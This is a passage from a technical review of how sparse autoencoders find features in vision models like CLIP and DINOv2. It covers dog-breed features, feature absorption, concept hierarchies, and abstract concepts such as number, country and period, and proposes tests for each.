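Entropy depends on how finely the labels divide a category, which complicates Fry's comparison. A feature for dogs with their tongues out could spread over all 118 of ImageNet's dog breed labels and reach an entropy of 6.9 bits. A feature for koalas with their eyes closed would have an entropy of 0, because koalas have only one label. So dog features would have a higher average entropy than koala features even if CLIP separated the breeds perfectly, as long as the dictionary also had features for poses, parts and coats. The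 number of breeds that have at least one feature of their own with an entropy near 0 would be more informative.

High entropy also does not distinguish a general dog feature from a meaningless one, because sixteen top images with sixteen different labels give 4 bits whether they show sixteen dog breeds or sixteen unrelated objects. Lim and colleagues therefore also look at the standard deviation of the label numbers. ImageNet numbers its categories according to a hierarchy of meaning, so the dog breeds have consecutive numbers. A feature that fired equally on every breed would have a standard deviation of about 34, compared with about 289 for one that fired equally on all 1,000 categories.

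### What a terrier feature might track instead

Suppose a test set contains 100 Border Terriers and 100 Norwich Terriers, another small breed with a rough coat, and a feature fires on 80 of the Border Terriers and 40 of the Norwich Terriers. As a Border Terrier feature, it has a precision of 80/120, or 0.67, a recall of 0.80, and an F1 of 0.73. If all the activations are equally strong, its label entropy is 0.92 bits.

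The feature clearly has something to do with Border Terriers, since it fires on them twice as often. But a feature for rough tan coats would produce exactly the same numbers if 80 of the Border Terriers and 40 of the Norwich Terriers had such coats. The cheapest check is to look at the 20 Border Terriers that it missed and the 40 Norwich Terriers that it fired on. If the missed dogs are all dark and the Norwich Terriers all tan, the feature probably tracks the coat. Other explanations need pictures chosen for the purpose:

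| Possible explanation | Pictures that would test it | Expected result for a breed feature |
|---|---|---|
| rough tan coat | dark or clipped Border Terriers; other breeds with rough tan coats | fires on the Border Terriers only |
| shape of the head | Border Terriers with the head out of view; other breeds with similar heads | fires on the Border Terriers only |
| pose | the same dogs standing, lying down and running | fires in every pose |
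| background | Border Terriers indoors; lawns without dogs | fires on the dogs only |

A feature that fails the head test might still be a breed feature. An expert may not recognise a Border Terrier from behind either, so missing such a picture is weaker evidence against the feature than missing a clear portrait of a dark-coated dog.

The scores also depend heavily on which other pictures are in the test set. Suppose we add 100 pictures of each of ImageNet's other 116 breeds and the feature fires on only 2% of them. Those 232 extra false positives would lower precision from 0.67 to 0.23 and F1 to 0.35. Replacing the Norwich Terriers with koalas would probably raise precision to 1. A breed feature's precision is therefore not very informative unless the test includes the breeds most likely to be confused with that breed.

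### The pug and Pomeranian features

Few published breed features have been tested in these ways. The examples in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, from July 2026, come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The SAE has 114,688 features and was trained on both image patches and words, so a single feature can respond to pictures, text or both. Other models named each feature by describing the parts of up to ten pictures and ten captions that activated it, then summarising what the descriptions had in common.

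The paper presents one feature as a pug feature and another as a Pomeranian feature, and concludes that the SAE can divide "dog" into finer concepts. Its footnotes give the full labels:

| Feature | Label from pictures | Label from text |
|---|---|---|
| pug | pug dog | the word "umpire" |
| Pomeranian | urban skyline with text elements | Pomeranian dog |

The pug feature may well respond to pugs in pictures, but it doesn't have one meaning across pictures and text. The Pomeranian feature fires on sentences about Pomeranians and isn't a visual breed feature. Because those sentences mention the dogs' fluffy coats and bright eyes, it could even be a feature for descriptions of fluffy animals.

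The method of choosing pictures also makes features look cleaner than they are. The researchers divided each picture into regions and measured how well the patches that activated a feature overlapped with a single region. They then ranked pictures by the feature's average activation multiplied by this overlap. A picture with an activation of 4 and an overlap of 0.9 scores 3.6, so it outranks one with an activation of 10 and an overlap of 0.3, which scores 3. The researchers did this to remove noise and get better names, but it also leaves out strong, scattered activations, which are part of the feature's behavior and evidence against the name.

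The paper attributes the pug feature to the breed's distinctive face, but the feature could represent either pugs or flat, wrinkled faces in general. Testing it on French Bulldogs, Boston Terriers, and pugs whose faces are hidden would help distinguish the two.

### Ten breeds and the position of the head

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, trained dictionaries only on ImageNet pictures of ten randomly chosen dog breeds. They used DINOv2, a model trained without captions, so any breed information in it did not come from breed names.

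They compared two kinds of input for the SAE. One was the usual activations. The other was a set of vectors called centroids, which describe how part of the network responds to small changes in its input. If $J$ is the matrix of these responses, with one row for each output and one column for each input, the centroid is

$$\mu = J^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

Each number in $\mu$ is the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes with one input. Two pictures have similar centroids if the network processes them similarly, even if their activations differ.

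The dictionaries were compared by taking a test picture and finding the six others whose sets of active features overlapped most with its own, by the same measure as TMS. With both kinds of input, the six showed the same breed as the test picture. With centroids, the dogs also consistently had their heads in the same position. A linear probe trained on the features recognised breeds in new pictures better with centroids, too.

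This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain information about breeds, but not that any single feature represents a breed. Features for folded ears, a rough coat and a short muzzle could together identify other Border Terriers without any feature for the breed itself. Even a breed feature wouldn't guarantee the result. Suppose the original picture activates features for its breed, a tan coat, a head turned left and grass. A picture that activates the last three and a feature for a different breed would share three of the five features active across the two pictures, a similarity of 0.6. A picture of the same breed with a tan coat and its head turned left, but with a sofa instead of grass, would have the same similarity.

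Walker and colleagues take the matching head positions as a sign that the centroid features are more coherent. The matching positions are useful for finding similar pictures, but they leave it unclear whether the dictionary has separate features for breed and head position or features for combinations, such as "Border Terrier facing left". Comparing individual features on the same breed in different poses would distinguish the two possibilities, because a breed feature should fire wherever the dog is looking.

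### Body parts and wing markings found without labels

If an SAE can find categories without labels, biologists might use one to find traits that nobody has described. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on traits that experts already knew, mostly using DINOv3, another model trained without captions.

The researchers began with ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled regions as belonging to 151 classes, such as "person" and "toilet". The SAE had 16,384 features and was trained only on ImageNet pictures. For each class, they used the labels to find the best single feature and measured its average precision. This score is 1 if ranking patches by the feature puts all those showing the class first, and low if they are scattered through the list. They counted a class as covered if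 the score was at least 0.3, a lenient standard.

The best features from a Matryoshka SAE with the TopK rule covered 87 classes (57.6%), compared with 26.4% for a plain SAE, 7.9% for principal component analysis, and 2.6% for k-means, which sorts patches into groups. When Beattie and colleagues switched from DINOv3 to Perception Encoder, a model trained to match images and text, coverage fell to 9.2%. They suggest that training on images alone produces activations that are easier to split into features. One comparison isn't enough to establish this, and they tested labelled regions, not whole pictures of a breed. But the drop is a reason not to assume that results from DINOv3 carry over to CLIP.

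Next they trained SAEs on 56,300 pictures of fish and looked for ten body parts in a separate set of 4,600. The best features covered seven of the ten, including the head, the dorsal fin and the eye. Parts that occupied more patches were easier to recover.

In both tests, the SAE learned without labels but the researchers needed labels to pick out the right feature from thousands. Their third experiment came closer to real discovery. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two species of butterfly whose local subspecies have evolved to look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 pictures of *Heliconius* butterflies and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species in three such pairs. This step used the species labels but no labels for traits. The ranking score, called selectivity, is

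$$\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right| \times 2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pictures in the two groups. $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the probability that the feature is more active on a random picture from one group than on a random picture from the other, with ties counting as half. Selectivity is 0 if the feature is no better than chance and 1 if it separates the groups completely. For the invented terrier feature, which fires on 80% of one breed and 40% of the other with equal strength, it would be 0.4.

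A co-author who specialises in the butterflies' wing patterns then examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Three to five of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the species apart, and the top feature matched in all three pairs. The traits were the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The highest-ranked picture labelled *melpomene* for one feature was actually an *erato*.

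Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work. The features that separated the subspecies represented markings rather than the subspecies themselves. Likewise, a feature that separates two dog breeds very well could represent only the shape of an ear.

### The model or the training pictures

Because ImageNet contains many dogs, it is hard to know what a breed feature shows about CLIP. Whether CLIP can distinguish breeds is a separate question from whether an SAE gives each breed its own feature.

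CLIP can tell many breeds apart. Lim and colleagues split the breeds in Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog pictures, into two halves. They report that CLIP, without any further training, named the right breed for 85% of the pictures in one half and 95% in the other. On a similar test with models of aircraft, its accuracy was only 22% and 28%. Each half of Oxford Pets has fewer than 20 breeds, so this test is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 118. But the results make it less likely that Fry's dog features mixed breeds simply because CLIP couldn't distinguish them, especially as Lim and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than Fry did.

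Whether a breed gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training pictures. This fits the fish experiment, where common parts were easier to recover than rare ones. It also fits a finding by Kissane and colleagues, cited in *Line of Sight* (2025), that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its dataset.

Lim and colleagues found that features learned on ImageNet picked out the same concepts in other datasets where those concepts occurred. Removing the features most often active for a category greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy, while removing the same number of random features made little difference at first. CLIP's later layers therefore use some of the information in these features, although a breed's most active features could include features for its coat and its usual background.

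To test directly whether breed features depend on the SAE's training images, one could train two SAEs of the same size on activations from the same CLIP model, one with all of ImageNet's dog images and one with only a few per breed. If the second SAE had no breed features but a linear probe on CLIP could still distinguish the breeds, this would show that CLIP encodes breed information but the SAE needs more than a few images of each breed to learn features for them.

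## Broad and narrow features: from animal to breed

A picture of a corgi is also a picture of a dog and an animal. If a dictionary had an accurate feature for each of these concepts, a picture of a corgi would activate all three, one of a Border Terrier only "dog" and "animal", and one of a koala only "animal". Features related in this way form a hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define one feature as the parent of another, its child, if the parent is active whenever the child is.

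Many of the dog features in Fry's dictionary fired on more than one breed. This is a fault in a feature for a single breed, but a general dog feature should fire on many breeds. To tell the two apart, one has to check which breeds a feature leaves out and which other features fire with it.

### The hierarchy in CLIP's own activations

An SAE can only find a hierarchy if the model's activations contain one. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings do. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of kinds and supplies ImageNet's categories, and represented each category, including broad ones such as "dog", by a single image vector. For each broad category, they set aside outliers and found the least similar remaining members. The violation rate is the share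 of unrelated categories that are at least as similar to the broad category as those members are. If the corgi were the breed least like the average dog, and 3% of unrelated categories were at least as similar to the average dog, the violation rate for "dog" would be 3%.

The average rate for CLIP's image vectors was 2.95%, compared with 32.93% when the researchers shuffled the tree. Raw pixels had a rate of 26.51% and an untrained CLIP encoder 27.88%, both about half the rate for their own shuffled trees. So part of the hierarchy exists because related things look alike, and training makes it much stronger. CLIP's text vectors had low rates only after training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this is because the caption of a labrador picture may contain "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of many breeds.

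This is evidence that the breeds lie close together in CLIP's vector space, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn one feature for all of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several features divide up one concept. A small dictionary might have a single dog feature where a larger one has dozens of breed features. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They consider this fairly harmless because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

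Feature absorption is more misleading, because the general feature still seems to be present. Suppose CLIP represents a corgi as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for dogs in general and one for whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition for language models. A single corgi feature that combines the two directions has a lower L1 penalty than two separate features, just as a merged feature for koalas and eucalyptus does.

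But many dogs aren't corgis, so the SAE still needs a dog feature for the rest. It therefore learns a corgi feature that includes the dog direction, and a "dog" feature that stays off for corgis and so means "dog other than a corgi".

Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four known features, the first active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four were active independently, an SAE with four features recovered them exactly. They then made the second feature active only when the first was. The SAE's version of the first now stayed off whenever the second was active, and its version of the second pointed along the sum of both. The other two features were unaffected. An ordinary SAE behaved the same way on a larger artificial hierarchy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

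Their best real example comes from Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

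Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature clearly replaces it. They tested only language-model SAEs, with first letters as the concepts. But absorption is caused by a sparsity rule combined with one concept implying another, and neither is specific to text. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, explains absorption using the pair "pig" and "mammal".

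### Why the usual scores miss it

ImageNet has two corgi categories, Pembroke and Cardigan, among its 118 dog breeds. Suppose a test set has 50 pictures of each breed, and a dog feature fires on every dog except the 100 corgis, and on no other images. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.98 (5,800/5,900), and its F1 is 0.99. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) does not count the missed corgis, and a grid of the images that activate the feature most would show only dogs.

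Calculating recall separately for each breed would expose the problem, since it would be 0 for both corgi breeds and 1 for every other breed. Overall recall also falls as more breed features absorb the dog direction. If the features for 60 breeds did so, the recall of the "dog" feature would fall to 0.49, and the feature would then mean something like "dog of a breed that has no feature of its own". An SAE trained on ImageNet may be especially prone to this because so many of its training pictures show dogs.

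### Height and coverage

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced two measures of how well a feature fits a broad category. Let $C$ be the set of ImageNet categories on which the feature fires. The lowest common hypernym, $h$, is the narrowest WordNet category that includes all of them, and $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet categories that belong to $h$. Then

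$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\omega \in C} \mathrm{dist}(\omega, h), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where the distance is the number of steps up the tree from a category to $h$. Height measures how general the concept is, and ontological coverage measures how much of it the feature includes.

For a feature that fires on Pembroke and Cardigan corgis, the lowest common hypernym is "corgi". Both breeds are one step below it, so the height is 1, and the coverage is 2/2, or 1. If the feature also fires on Border Terriers, the lowest common hypernym becomes "dog". The corgis are two steps below "dog" and the Border Terrier three, so the height rises to 2.33, and the coverage falls to 3/118, or 0.03.

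One stray category can sharply lower the coverage of an otherwise good feature. A feature that fired on all 118 dog breeds and on teapots would have a coverage of only about 0.12, because the narrowest category containing both dogs and teapots includes nearly everything in ImageNet. A feature that fires on a single category, by contrast, always has a coverage of 1. Absorption lowers coverage only slightly if few breeds are missing. The dog feature that misses both corgis would have a coverage of 116/118, or 0.98.

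Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model. At layer 24, most features fired either on one category or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven kinds of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. At layer 36, 90 features fired on more than one category and had full coverage. They included features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and the group that contains sharks and rays.

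Since DINOv2 learned from images without captions, these groupings can't come from shared words. But the 90 features are less than 1% of the 12,288 in the dictionary, and full coverage is much easier for a small group. The whale feature fired on killer whales and grey whales, which also look fairly similar, whereas a dog feature would need to fire on all 118 breeds. The measures also cover only one feature at a time, so they don't show whether the whale feature stays on when a feature for killer whales fires.

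### Matryoshka features and the tree of species

Pach and colleagues tested whether the nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE correspond to levels of a real hierarchy. They trained the SAE on CLIP's vectors for iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs labelled by species. The nested dictionaries had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, sizes based on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

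For each feature, the researchers took the 16 top-activating images, found the lowest common ancestor of every pair in the tree of species, and averaged the depths of these ancestors. A depth of 2, for example, means the pictured species typically share a phylum but belong to different classes. If the levels matched the tree exactly, the average depths would be about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Features added at this level | Rank it was sized to match | Depth for an exact match | Average depth found | Average MS |
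|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom | 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 13 | phylum | 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 53 | class | 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 290 | order | 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 1,177 | family | 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues note that depth correlates with level and suggest that the Matryoshka hierarchy can be aligned with the human one. The figures support only a weaker claim, that later features tend to be more specific. Average depth rises by 0.73 from the first level to the last, whereas an exact match would give a rise of 4. The average falls between the first two levels and hardly changes between the third and fourth. The first level's average is also based on only three features.

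Using only top images probably makes the early features look too narrow. A feature for all plants might fire most strongly on 16 photographs of orchids, and it would then be given the depth of an orchid feature. The steady rise in MS, which takes account of weaker activations, is better evidence that the features become more specific. Neither measure tests whether specific features fire alongside the broader ones that cover them, such as a feature for a particular bird alongside a feature for all birds. Without the same figures for an ordinary SAE, it is hard to know how much the Matryoshka training contributed.

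### Nested limits on the number of active features

A second kind of Matryoshka SAE keeps one dictionary and nests the TopK limits instead. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs for CLIP on CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. During training, the SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first from the 64 most active features, then from the top 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss sums the errors of all these reconstructions, which is meant to make the few strongest features capture the coarse content of a picture and leave the details to the rest.

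As evidence of hierarchy, they rebuilt activations from more and more features, starting with the strongest. Ordinary TopK SAEs stopped improving soon after the number of features passed the limit used in training, while the Matryoshka versions kept improving. This lets one dictionary give either a short or a detailed description of a picture, but it is weak evidence for a hierarchy of concepts. Principal component analysis also gives better reconstructions with each added component, and its components need not be related as "dog" is to "corgi". The strongest feature for a picture of a corgi could be the corgi feature, with "dog" far down the list or absent.

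Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried to name the features by comparing their directions with CLIP's vectors for common words. Under their strictest conditions, 140 of the 6,144 features in one Matryoshka SAE got a valid name, compared with 134 to 238 in TopK SAEs of the same size. General words made naming harder because a word like "mammal" could be similar to both a cat feature and a dog feature. Families of concepts were harder still, because one condition requires the best word to match at least twice as well as the second best, and a feature for dogs will usually be close to several related words. Features without a valid name may therefore still have a clear meaning, and the researchers say they can't draw firm conclusions with the vocabulary they used.

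### Requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a hierarchy of features should satisfy and tested six types of SAE against it. Apart from the basic requirement that each feature be interpretable, for which they use MS as a rough check, there are six:

| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
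| The parent is more general than the child | share of pairs in which the parent has the lower MS |
| Children of one parent are related | similarity between the children's top images |
| An active child implies an active parent | share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | share of pictures activating both on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
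| Parent and child activations rise together | rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

The first measure uses MS to estimate how specific a feature is. This works well for ordinary objects. When Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's own categories, the broader category had the lower MS in 94% of pairs. However, those categories came from correct labels. A muddled feature also has a low MS, so it would count as the "more general" parent of almost any clean feature.

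The requirement that the parent be at least as active is debatable too. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may reasonably assign more confidence to a picture showing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken, so they expect the rule to hold on average and not for every picture. The rule also depends on scale, because an activation measures how much of a feature's direction the SAE uses in its reconstruction, which isn't the same as confidence. If the details specific to corgis take up more of CLIP's vector than what corgis share with other dogs, the corgi feature will be more active than the dog feature even in a perfect hierarchy. The rank correlation avoids this problem because it compares each feature only with itself on other pictures.

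### Results for six types of SAE

Most SAEs don't come with a list of parents and children, so Grandien and colleagues had to construct one. They made one feature the parent of another if at least 90% of the second feature's total activation fell on pictures that also activated the first. They then removed very small groups and parents with an implausible number of children. These are the average results for CLIP over three training runs, with dictionaries of about 6,140 features:

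| SAE | How it is meant to produce a hierarchy | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | no special method | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | small dictionaries inside larger ones | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits | several TopK limits at once | 3,341 | 1,147 |
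| H-SAE | 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | features chosen one at a time | 0 | 0 |

If a corgi feature has absorbed the dog direction and the dog feature stays off for corgis, the 90% rule doesn't link the two as parent and child. The worst cases of absorption therefore don't lower the activation scores and show up only as missing links.

The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well on meaning, in that parents were usually more general than their children and siblings were similar. But children were rarely active when their parents were, and their activation strengths were largely inconsistent. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse. Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, but their features were mostly abstract, and parents were more general than their children about as often as expected by chance.

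The SAE with nested limits, the type that Zaigrajew and colleagues proposed, was the only one with a substantial third level. Its specific features also activated most consistently alongside general ones. However, specificity differed most clearly between its first and second levels, and the deeper levels were about equally specific. Some of the depth may be duplication, since about 1,700 of its features had a sibling so similar that more than half of the images that activated either one activated both.

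In H-SAE, designed by Muchane and colleagues, a child feature can fire only if its parent does, which rules out hard absorption within each group. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced a "marriage" feature with children for engagement and divorce. On images, however, many of the children had no recognisable meaning, and the children almost never had a higher MS than their parents. MP-SAE produced no hierarchy for CLIP, probably because it chooses each feature to reconstruct what the previous ones left over, so similar features rarely fire together.

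The pattern was broadly the same for DINOv2 and for Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also takes images. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty comes more from how the SAEs are trained than from the models themselves.

Individual examples are more encouraging, but they also show that a grouping can satisfy the rules without being a hierarchy of kinds. In the SAE with nested limits, one bird feature has children for various birds, and a chicken feature has children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird group also includes angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent, "pool", combines swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These have little in common visually, but captions use the same word for two of them, so CLIP's training brings them together.

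### Soft absorption

Even when a parent feature and its child are both active, a stronger child activation can weaken the parent's. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. In hard absorption, the parent is inactive, like the dog feature earlier. Suppose a corgi picture contains 2 units of the dog direction, and each unit of the corgi feature's activation supplies half a unit of it. When the corgi feature has an activation of 1, it supplies 0.5 and the dog feature supplies the other 1.5. At an activation of 3, the dog feature supplies only 0.5. At 4, the corgi feature supplies all 2 units and the dog feature is inactive, so the absorption is hard.

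In this example, the dog feature is least active on the pictures with the strongest corgi signal, so ranking pictures by its activation would put the clearest corgis last. The average correlation between parent and child features was positive for every SAE that produced a hierarchy, but each had many groups in which the correlation was negative. The Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce hard absorption, still had this problem.

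Grandien and colleagues conclude that both forms of absorption systematically damage the hierarchies, and that fixing them may require rethinking the sparsity rules. They suggest that an SAE with more active features and a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser SAE without a consistent hierarchy. Its features would probably be less monosemantic, since Pach and colleagues found that the average MS fell from 0.37 to 0.07 as the number of active features rose from 1 to 50.

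## Features for number, relations, place, period and style

An abstract visual concept is one whose instances, unlike corgis, need not look alike. Examples include "three of something", "the 1950s", "one animal eating another" and Italy, which could be represented by a plate of lasagne in one picture and an ambulance in another. Many of these concepts also apply across different branches of the hierarchy that runs from corgi to dog to animal, since there can be three corgis, three teapots or three clouds. As with symmetry, a feature for an abstract concept may get a low MonoSemanticity score even if it works perfectly.

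Fry's 2024 dictionary had many features that seemed to track abstract concepts. None of the synthetic pictures that Fry published were for these features, so their names rest on grids of top-activating images alone. In each case, a concrete cue might explain the same images:

| Kind of concept | Reported examples | Cue that might explain them |
|---|---|---|
| number | a pair, a trio | how much of the picture the objects cover |
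| relation | animals eating other animals | open jaws, two animals touching |
| relation | repeated identical animals or people | a pattern that repeats across the picture |
| place and culture | Italy, Turkey, France | writing, flags, vehicle markings |
| period | the First World War era, the 1950s | greyscale or faded film, old vehicles |
| style and image quality | pixelation, chromatic aberration | square blocks, coloured fringes |

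The pair and the trio come from descriptions of an attention head in CLIP, and the other examples are Fry's.

### Number

Number is hard to isolate because other properties change with it, such as the total area the objects cover. Suppose each object in a set of photographs covers 10% of the picture, and a feature fires whenever objects cover more than 25% in total. It will fire on three objects but not on two, so its top images will make it look like a feature for "three or more". But it would also fire on two objects that cover 15% each and miss three that cover 5% each.

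Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, made 10,800 synthetic images in which they varied number, object size and arrangement independently, and removed texture, shape and colour step by step. Linear probes could read number from early layers of the vision encoders, so an SAE could plausibly find number features there. However, a probe can combine many directions, and its success doesn't show that the model uses any of them. Fu and colleagues also found that differences in performance between models depended more on the language model than on the vision encoder.

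A model can contain information about number and still count badly. According to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), evaluations from 2023 to 2025 found that models recognised objects well but often miscounted five or more of them. *Counting Circuits* (2026) examines which attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, matter for counting. Some of the important heads attend strongly to the image, and others hardly attend to it. If later heads assemble the count, a feature in the image encoder may represent only "a few" or "many". Researchers can test this by changing the feature and checking whether the number of things in a generated picture changes, as Gytis Daujotas tried in 2024.

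### Relations

A feature for animals eating other animals should depend on what one animal is doing to the other. A picture of a cat carrying a kitten in its mouth would be a good test, because the kitten is in the cat's jaws but isn't being eaten. Wallpaper with a repeated flower could test Fry's "repeated identical animals or people" feature, because it has repetition but no animals or people.

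CLIP's training does little to make it represent who does what to whom. A batch with a picture of a snake eating a frog is unlikely to include a caption about a frog eating a snake, so CLIP could match the picture to its caption almost as well by detecting only a snake, a frog and an open mouth.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports a CLIP feature for accidents. It fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, but also on damaged metal in general. Its response to cartoons is evidence against it being a simple texture detector. Testing it on images of a scrapyard and of an undamaged car that has slid into a ditch would help show whether it responds to accidents or to damaged metal.

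Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) give the other example in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, a CLIP feature that fires on horses, skis, snowboards, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis. They connect it with the English verb "to ride" and think it relies solely on textual information, because the objects look so different. But many such pictures show a person balanced on top of something outdoors, which is a visual similarity. Testing the feature on pictures of seated bus passengers, who also "ride" in English but have a different posture, would help distinguish the two explanations.

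### Countries and their cues

Fry's France feature fired on the national football team's kit and a Rafale fighter jet, and the Turkey feature fired on a yellow Turkish school bus. The Italy feature's top images included a page of Italian writing, many ambulances, and a dog photograph with a watermark from a website ending in ".it". Fry attributed the many ambulances to ImageNet, which has a category for ambulances but none for Italian things.

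The watermark probably activated the feature, since nothing else about the dog picture was obviously Italian. The feature might represent a rich concept that connects a web address with an ambulance, or it might only detect Italian text, which ambulances also carry. Blurring the lettering on the ambulances would show how much the feature depends on it.

Some later examples depend less on writing. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose own outputs are sparse features. Its "British" feature fires on currency, buildings and food. They took its top images from 80,000 random web pictures, so ImageNet's categories can't have shaped the selection. The words that activate it most are mainly names of cities, a pattern they saw in many geographical features. These words fit the label "places in Britain" at least as well as "British culture".

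Stevens and colleagues also tested near misses, which a grid of top images leaves out:

| Feature | Fires on | Stays off for |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag, the pavement pattern at Copacabana | Machu Picchu, the Argentinian flag |
| Germany | the Brandenburg Gate, national team uniforms, Oktoberfest | the Belgian flag |
| United States | national symbols, a portrait of George Washington | a portrait of Louis XIV |

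The Belgian flag is a particularly good comparison because it has nearly the same colours as the German one. These comparisons make it unlikely that the features detect flags or portraits in general. But they use only a handful of hand-picked pictures, so they don't show how often the features give false positives or miss instances.

### When a bundle of cues amounts to a concept

People also recognise Italy from cues such as writing, food and uniforms, so a feature that relies on these cues could still represent Italy. But researchers treat a neuron's firing on both cellphones and rulers as a sign of polysemanticity, even though these are also a set of cues. One difference is that we can use a concept to predict new examples. If a feature fires on Italian ambulances, lasagne and ".it" addresses because it represents Italy, it should also fire on the uniform of the carabinieri. Knowing that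 a neuron fires on cellphones and rulers doesn't help us predict what else will activate it.

This gives a practical test, which is to name the feature from some kinds of cue and try it on others. For Fry's Italy feature, three possible names lead to different predictions:

| Picture | "ambulance" | "Italian writing" | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ambulance | fires | stays off | stays off |
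| Italian ambulance with its lettering blurred | fires | stays off | fires |
| Tuscan landscape without text | stays off | stays off | fires |
| Italian menu in a New York restaurant | stays off | fires | unclear |

The last prediction is unclear because "Italy" could mean a place or a culture. Someone has to decide which meaning applies before the test can be evidence for or against the name.

Researchers should also calculate recall separately for each kind of cue, just as they would for each breed with a dog feature. If a feature fires on 90% of pictures with Italian writing but only 5% of Italian landscapes, "Italian writing" is a better name for it than "Italy".

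There is some reason to take a feature seriously when it groups varied images. An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by merging things that appear together, such as koalas and eucalyptus, into one feature. Italian ambulances and watermarked dogs don't appear together, so merging them wouldn't lower the penalty unless CLIP already gave them a shared direction. CLIP's training could easily produce one, since captions for both kinds of picture may contain "Italy" or "Italian". SAEs also learn some muddled features, so this is only modest evidence that any particular varied feature is meaningful.

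### Period, style and image quality

The top images of Fry's First World War feature included a biplane and the ocean liner *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*. The feature might track the period, but it might also track old vehicles or the look of old photographs. A colour photograph of a biplane at a modern air show would test whether the feature responds to the vehicle or to the look of the photograph, and greyscale photographs from 1916 and 1936 would test whether it distinguishes dates. As with Italy, whoever names a period feature has to decide whether the name covers images that depict the period, such as a still from a recent film set in the 1950s, or only images made during it.

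Cornet and colleagues found CLIP features for greyscale, blurry "old" photographs. Recent artistic greyscale photographs activated different features, so lack of colour can't fully explain the result. Still, looking old is much less specific than belonging to a particular decade.

Pixelation and chromatic aberration (coloured fringes caused by a lens) are abstract in a more limited sense. A pixelated dog and a pixelated bridge show different things, but they share a pattern of square blocks. For both concepts, the visual cue is almost the same as the concept. They are also the easiest to test, because a researcher can pixelate any photograph without changing what it shows and compare the feature's activation before and after. This is impossible for Italy or the 1950s, because changing the place or period also changes the content.

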